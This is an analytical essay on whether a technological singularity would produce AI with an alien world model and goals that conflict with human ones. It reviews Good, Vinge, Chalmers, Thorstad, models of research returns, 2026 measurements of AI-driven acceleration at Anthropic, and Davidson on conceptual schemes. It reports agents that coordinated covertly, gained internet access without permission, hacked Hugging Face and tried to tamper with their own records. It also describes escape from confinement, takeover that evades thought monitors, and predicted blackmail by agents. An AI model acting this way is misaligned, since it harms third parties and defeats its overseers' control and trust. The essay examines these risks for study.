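# Would a technological singularity produce AI that understands the world differently from humans and conflicts with human goals?

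## The claim and the four steps it rests on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives technological change beyond what humans can predict or control. In the usual account, it begins with AI systems that can do AI research. They design better systems, which design better ones in turn, and soon the machines are as far above people as people are above other animals. Some writers also argue that such machines would understand the world differently from us, want different things, and therefore come into conflict with us. These are separate claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

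### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, described the mechanism in a lecture at IBM before it had its name. Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that once engineers had one good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result for people could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good gave that advice in one sentence and did not say how to do it.

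Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else. Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most quotations omit this condition.

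So Good was sure about the explosion but made no promise about control. Machines would design the later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use, though he thought people would probably build the first one in their own image. He grew more pessimistic with age. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because he thought competition between nations would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

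The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its lasting name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating "what ifs" in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between us and other animals. He wrote that past that point "our models must be discarded".

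Vinge was also much more pessimistic about control than Good had been in 1965. He thought confinement would fail, and compared the machine to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also considered building rules into the machine, but thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it plainly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous version.

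If nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, as Vinge claims, then nobody can foresee that machines would turn against us. A contributor to an online debate about his essay, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued that creatures with only crude models of human behaviour still predict the parts that matter to them well enough to survive alongside us. People might likewise draw a few simple conclusions about how vastly superior minds would behave without following their thoughts, and the argument for conflict requires at least that much foresight.

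### The terms

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but progress in chips did not accelerate out of control.

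A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the outcome of a singularity more strictly, as systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. Neither definition specifies the system's goals.

A *world model* is what a system has learned that lets it predict how its environment behaves. Anyone who finds the light switch at home in the dark is using one. An *ontology* is the set of things and distinctions a world model uses to describe the world. A sailor may predict a storm by thinking in terms of gusts, swell and the look of the cloud, while a forecasting program may predict the same storm using pressure, temperature and humidity at points on a grid.

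A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. If a man runs for a bus to get to his daughter's school play, catching the bus is an *instrumental goal*, which he wants as a means to something else, and seeing the play may be the *final goal*, which he wants for its own sake. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or humanity would want it to pursue. *Conflict* here means that each side acts in ways that set back the other's goals, so two parties can want different things without ever being in conflict.

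### The argument

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. AI systems improve themselves until they are far beyond us.
2. Their understanding of the world departs from ours.
3. Their goals depart from ours.
4. The difference in goals produces conflict.

The first step is a forecast about technology, and AI researchers remain divided over it, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records. In a September 2026 post that Fortune (2026) quoted, OpenAI still stressed that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

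The first step could happen without the second. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that differs from ours in more than speed. He suggested that a sped-up dog's mind would not reach human insight even after a thousand years. A weakly superhuman machine could outpace every human institution and still think in our terms.

The same distinction came up at a meeting in October 2026, where the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's working group listed conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The proposals ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing AI from sending probes across the universe. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) concluded that the participants had been imagining different outcomes, which he sorted into three levels. At the first level, AI is a much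 more powerful version of today's, which hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily but stays mostly within the digital world. At the second, it also acts in the physical world, running factories and robots, but still reasons in terms that people can understand. At the third, it conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way, and people cannot understand what it is doing. Only the third level includes step 2. Conitzer is not sure how anyone would show that self-improvement would stop at the second level, and he doubts that many people have thought hard about which level to expect.

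He compares the third level to the position of a dog whose owner is choosing between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before the park, but it has no useful opinion about the move and hardly understands it even afterwards. This gap in understanding deprives the dog of a say in the decision, even if the owner is devoted to it. A similar gap between humans and AI would be a real loss of control, since even an AI that sought our guidance could not get much from us, but it would not yet be a conflict.

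### Why the steps are independent

Suppose a physicist and her small child are in a cold house. The physicist thinks of heat flowing through the walls at a rate that depends on the insulation and the difference in temperature. The child knows that the radiator is nice and the window is horrid. Their ontologies barely overlap, so step 2 holds between them. Step 3 does not, because they both want the house warm and the mother's better model makes her better at achieving that.

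In his 1959 lecture, Good in effect separated learning from goals. He described a learner as something that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it, and that uses experience to improve the procedure. By this definition, a system could learn without limit and still have its original aim. Real systems may not fit the definition so neatly, and a better world model could disrupt a goal defined in terms of the old one, but that would need a separate argument. So would the opposite hope, that greater understanding brings better goals. It conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

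Suppose two armies use the same map, agree about where the river can be forded, and both know that whoever holds the ridge will win. They fight over the ridge because they understand it in the same way. Here step 4 holds without step 2. In one sense the armies even have the same goal, to hold the ridge, but they clash because each wants it for itself. A difference in goals in step 3 therefore has to include a difference over who benefits.

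Parties with the same final goals can also come into conflict because they understand a situation differently, and this kind of conflict doesn't require step 3. Two doctors who both want a patient to live may fight over whether to operate. Similarly, an AI system that shared our final goals might resist our instructions because it saw dangers we could not.

An AI can also be strange without being hostile. Vinge was pessimistic, but he observed that people evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from fighting animals. He still expected the world after the singularity to be deeply strange, even if it came about benignly. Different goals don't always conflict, either. If one neighbour grows roses and the other restores clocks, neither has any reason to interfere. Those who expect a clash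 with AI usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival.

### Conflict without a different understanding

One step can be false while the others hold, so someone who rejects step 2 has ruled out only one route to conflict. The simplest remaining route is an AI system with the wrong goals and an ordinary view of the world. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its agents to work, in isolation from one another, on tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Neither the coordination nor the tampering involved an alien understanding of the world,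 but the agents still acted against the interests of the people who ran them and of the company they attacked.

Hostile goals can also come from people. A system that faithfully serves one government or small group conflicts with everyone that group wants to dominate. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. The rivals would be acting on a shared and quite possibly correct understanding of the situation.

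Conitzer models such a race as a game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer gains 1 by starting, but each start also does an expected damage of *r* to each developer. Starting therefore changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does, so a self-interested developer starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. If neither starts, both get 0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ½ and 1, because each developer does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. For example, if *r* is ¾, both start and each loses half a unit.

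The result changes if the damages do not add up, for example because a catastrophe can happen only once. With *r* at 3/2, a lone developer would then be foolish to start. But if the other has already started, a developer gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by joining in. Two sensible developers can therefore end up in the disaster, with neither gaining by stopping alone. In every version, the developers know the same payoffs and agree on all the facts, and the machines do not need to have goals.

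Step 2 may matter to the argument for conflict because it affects how an AI could act against humans, more than its motive for doing so. Conitzer points to the takeover story in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which the AI's thoughts drift into something like a different language. Safeguards that look for bad thoughts then miss them, and the takeover itself proceeds by fairly mundane steps. A gap in understanding makes it harder to detect a hostile system and to confirm that a friendly one is friendly.

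### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this claim in September 2026 in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and no description that people can fully understand captures the resulting system's overall behaviour. Machine intelligence therefore comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence. He argues that we cannot assume it holds human principles by default, or that it generalizes from them as people do.

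The second half of that thesis is less familiar. A new employee who is told not to give out customers' addresses will see that phone numbers are covered too, because she extends the rule roughly as her employer would. Pachocki thinks that a machine may learn the rule and extend it differently, and he sees the Hugging Face incident as an example. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He expects the difficulty to grow, because smarter systems work with higher-level concepts and in situations further from their training.

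This lets him connect steps 2 and 3 without assuming that a machine acquires a strange new desire. He separates *goal alignment*, whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it was given, from *value alignment*, whether it can hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or in conflict. A system could do well on the first and badly on the second. He also accepts steps 1 and 4. He strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he predicts that some agents will pursue their own objectives by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them.

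Pachocki's inference from origins is weaker than the claim in his title. If a mind came about by a different process, that is a good reason not to take its principles for granted, but it does not show that they differ. A clerk and a pocket calculator, for example, reach the same total by entirely different means. In the sentence itself, Pachocki claims only that the principles should not be taken for granted. The process is also partly human, since developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing. One of the two families of alignment methods he describes tries to build on what the model learned from that writing, but he does not think this approach holds up well. Under enough training on very hard objectives, a model that starts out with "aligned" thoughts can learn to change them until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

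## How fast AI could improve itself

AI systems already help to build their successors. Step 1 requires that help to keep growing until AI systems are far more capable than humans. The pace also matters for the later steps, since faster progress leaves people less time to check each new system.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's short passage about the intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

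1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true without any dramatic acceleration.

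Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. If they copy a brain neuron by neuron, copying it more carefully won't make it cleverer. With machine learning, though, developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Chalmers calls this an extendible method, and he expects that human-level AI will either come from such a method or help people find one.

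The third premise rests on Good's reasoning that better designers would build even better designers. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which says that whenever one system is more intelligent than another, it is also better at designing intelligent systems, by a proportionate amount. He thinks this thesis is the most promising place to attack the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

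He defends the thesis briefly, suggesting that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers also shows that the argument works without treating intelligence as a single quantity, as long as some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and other abilities increase with it. He considers it an open question which abilities would do so. Machines could therefore quickly surpass people in programming and calculation without a similar gain in wisdom.

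### The returns parameter

The proportionality thesis covers the size of each improvement but not the time it takes. Chalmers describes an extreme scenario for the timing, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In this scenario, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series is over within four years. But this assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, and in most fields later improvements take more.

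Economic models of AI progress capture this with a returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software performance here means how much developers can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. For performance to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that their research speed rises in step with their performance. After each doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes

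2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.2, the second doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, but the systems work twice as fast, so it takes 0.89 years. The third takes 0.79 years. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into about nine years. If *r* is 0.8, the second doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 years, and each later one takes longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, performance doubles every year.

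Nothing physical can double infinitely many times, because energy is finite, any given task takes some minimum amount of computation, and a training run takes time. As software approaches those limits, further research improves it less and less, *r* falls below 1, and the doublings slow down. The limits could still be a long way off, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to them. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take 6.3 years with *r* at 1.2 and almost 25 years with *r* at 0.8. AI could therefore still become superintelligent if *r* were below 1, though without an explosion.

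The assumption that research speed keeps step with performance matters as much as *r* does. If each doubling of performance made research only 1.41 times faster, then even with *r* at 1.2 each doubling would take 26% longer than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which plays the part of *r*;
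- how strongly research effort responds to AI capability;
- how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in human labour or computing power. This is called a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In this model, full automation is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion if the product is below 1, whereas Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines.

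### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumptions about growth. He argues that the hypothesis requires growth to stay extremely fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, which is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026.

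Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up its rate of progress only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than from who studies it.

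He is right about the difficulty, but *r* already accounts for it. In the example with *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, and progress still accelerates. The chip industry is a more extreme case. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That puts *r* at about 5. Even so, progress in chips did not become self-accelerating, because people still did most of the research.

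Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r*, the return to research, for AI software by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. The published figures vary widely. One estimate from 2025 has efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale. Another from the same year gives 3.5-fold for training as a whole, and one from 2026 gives tenfold. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole grew threefold a year, the three efficiency estimates would put *r* at about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. These values range from a slowdown to a very rapid explosion, so the existing data cannot show which to expect. No public data show how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

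Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips, which would limit their progress unless they could learn as much from fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

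Some improvements also have ceilings. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to help much more with some parts of the work than with others, which would produce a "growth spurt" that stalls when the other parts start to limit overall progress. On the other hand, a more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. They expect this economic loop to work more slowly than the loop through software.

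The physical limits that Thorstad describes are already visible in hardware. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. An AI could improve its software without a new factory, but it would still need electricity and machines to run on.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that more computing power adds disappointingly little intelligence. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, each equal gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument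 can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. For the feedback loop, the useful measure is how much better AI speeds up research.

Thorstad's case against the proportionality thesis is clearly stronger than Chalmers's defence of it. Chalmers's Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and a single example cannot show that the gains would continue. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and it is not obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

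This leaves Chalmers without a good argument for sustained growth, but it does not show that growth will stop early. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not do much to stop a process that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is strongest against predictions of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, and much weaker against predictions of a burst that fits several years of progress into one.

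### What happened at Anthropic

Some direct measurements existed by the end of 2026. Most concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and many are the company's own figures or its employees' estimates.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation. In a METR (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI tools but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR saw reasons to doubt even those value estimates.

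Better evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing test scores of released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

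That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

A faster rise in scores does not show that AI caused it. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a recent jump more plausibly came from other causes, such as a larger model, than from more productive researchers. METR had much better data and was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp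 of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that the removals included most of the evidence its team found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The reasoning also deserves some caution because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion and METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting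 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about twelve times as productive, a much higher figure than METR's. They may well have exaggerated, but both figures could still be right. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up research work without directly supplying more chips or data, and that each new idea is harder to find than the last. Research work must therefore go much more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

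Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company's judgement of whether it had reached that point changed over the year. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave an estimate just below 2 in the private version of that report and said it might plausibly be above 2. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July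 models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In November, Anthropic published two assessments of its own that seem to contradict each other, but one covered a single model and the other its wider progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, says that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

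### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI progress could double in speed without continuing to accelerate. A factory that doubles its output by buying a better machine has a feedback loop only if that machine helps build another that doubles output again, and so on. Otherwise, output doubles only once. METR measured a change in speed while Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so its result cannot show that progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped.

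*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and AI can improve quickly for other reasons while the number stays below 1.

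In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to a self-sustaining loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. In their model, the loop sustains itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about three-fifths of what the loop needs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the feedback is getting stronger, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Cunningham and one co-author work at METR, and the paper came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

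They also warn that the loop could speed up progress in only some areas. AI might become very good at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improve much less at work that is hard to check or short of data. The research loop would then run on its own with little effect on the wider economy. This is Chalmers's worry about which abilities improve together, and it matters to step 1 because a superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually all domains.

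Forecasts for the next few years differ partly because people mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". For the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it often means that no human needs to take part, a much stricter standard than AI systems contributing to the research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says that people still direct the research, as OpenAI had also stressed, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI is aiming for an AI model that can advance deep-learning research by March 2028.

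METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that finding. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Such extrapolation is risky because the trend's slope is so uncertain, but cautious forecasts have also done poorly. According to the same post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

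Chalmers thought that the most likely obstacle was motivation, meaning that people or machines would choose not to take the next step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to require such restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in an essay of 30 November he called full self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and said that today's AI cannot do it yet but may soon be able to. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it bars each new frontier model from research on later models, other than safety work, for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Each cycle would then last at least that long, so the intervals in the worked example could not shrink towards zero, whatever the value of *r*. The requirement would bind only companies subject to that law, and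 Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

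## What it means for two minds to understand the world differently

Step 2 of the argument holds that if AI systems come to surpass people in virtually all domains, they would understand the world differently from us. That could mean any of five things, and the case for conflict does not depend on all of them.

### Five differences

The simplest difference is that one mind *knows more* than the other. A harbour pilot knows that a sandbank has shifted since the last chart came out, and the captain of a visiting ship does not. The pilot can explain this in one sentence because the captain already knows what a sandbank is.

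Two people can also *hold different beliefs*. Two captains see the same low barometer reading, but one expects a gale and the other thinks the barometer is broken. They mean the same thing by "gale", so they know what they disagree about, and the night's weather will settle it.

They can also *divide the world into different concepts*. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blue, and *siniy*, for darker blue, where English speakers say "blue". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example but adds that having a word for something is different from being able to represent it. An English speaker can see the difference between the two blues and learn the Russian words in a minute. Other distinctions, such as the ones a radiologist sees in a scan, take years to learn.

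Two minds can *have different experiences*. The best-known example is the bat in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974). Most bats perceive by sonar, which lets them judge distance, size, shape and motion about as precisely as we do by sight. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in the mouth is only imagining what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel thinks that bats have experiences, and that we can form only a rough idea of what those experiences are like.

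He thought the two species still share a common world. A Martian without eyes would never know what lightning looks like to us, but it could study lightning as a physical event and understand it as well as we do.

The last difference is *having concepts that the other mind cannot acquire*. Nagel distinguishes this from not having found a concept yet. He writes that transfinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. But there might also be facts that humans could never grasp, however long the species lasted, because our minds cannot work with the right kind of concept. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes how Nagel later defended this idea by arguing that people whose mental age stays at nine cannot conceive of some things that other adults can, and that there might be beings whose minds exceed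 ours by as much.

### Which differences the argument needs

Step 1 already implies that AI systems would know more than we do and would reject some of our false beliefs, so step 2 adds something only if it means more than this. A doctor knows more than her patients and disagrees with some of them, but people don't consider her mind alien for that reason.

The argument also doesn't depend on an AI having different experiences from ours. An AI might have strange experiences or none at all, and like the Martian it could still predict where lightning will strike.

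Step 2 therefore depends on the AI's concepts. An AI that sorted the world into categories we don't use might misapply our instructions, even if we could learn those categories. Pachocki's worry that a machine might learn a rule and extend it to the wrong cases is an example, because which cases count as similar depends on the categories used. If we could never learn the AI's categories, we would be at Conitzer's third level, and no amount of study would let us check its reasoning.

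People who describe AI as an alien mind often mean something weaker than that it has concepts humans are incapable of having. Pierucci and colleagues read Pachocki's "alien mind" as mainly a claim about where machine intelligence comes from and what it can do. Others call an AI alien because its goals differ from ours, even though we could describe those goals. Still others are referring to scientific ideas that human researchers were unlikely to think of but can understand once someone explains them.

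### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that the idea of a completely alien way of understanding the world is intelligible. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) describes a conceptual scheme as a system of categories that organizes experience, which is close to an ontology in the sense used in this subject. He assumes that people share a scheme if they can translate their languages into each other. If speakers had a wholly alien scheme, then, we could not translate any significant part of their language.

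It is hard to see how we could tell that such a thing was a language. Davidson thinks that any evidence that we cannot translate some noises is also evidence that they aren't speech. He wants to argue for this rather than assume it, so he looks for another test of what makes something a conceptual scheme. People who believe in alien schemes usually say that a scheme either *organizes* the world or *fits* it.

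We can organize a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Similarly, a language can organize the world only by picking out things in it. If we can say which things those are, we can translate much of the language.

As for fitting, Davidson argues that a theory is true if it fits all possible evidence, so an alien scheme would be largely true but impossible for us to translate. He then argues that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to produce, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we could not write such a statement for an alien sentence, and we would not know what we meant by calling the sentence true.

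Reaching the alien language through an intermediate one does not help. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Our only reason to believe this would be that a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, and then we would wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

Davidson also considers partial failure, where we can translate much of a language but not all of it, but his argument is weaker there. Suppose you are watching a ketch sail by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the shorter one stands. Your companion may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses the word differently. To interpret anyone, we have to assume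 that they are right about most things, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. After we assume this, nothing forces us to attribute the remaining differences to concepts rather than beliefs.

This blurs the line between having different beliefs and having different concepts, but the differences remain. Davidson accepts that one language may contain terms that have no match in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps when they are local, because we can translate the rest of the language. Local gaps are enough for the singularity argument. An AI could discuss the weather and the law in ordinary English while basing its decisions on some distinctions that nobody could express in English.

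Davidson's argument is also about speakers, and we have other evidence about machines. We can check a forecasting program's predictions against the rain without translating any of the numbers inside it. Davidson could rightly reply that we must at least understand the predictions, but the part we understand might be very small. If a program prints only the chance of rain, that is the only idea we need to share with it, and the program may predict it correctly using thousands of quantities that nobody can name. Davidson might well refuse to call those quantities concepts, but they would still determine what the program does.

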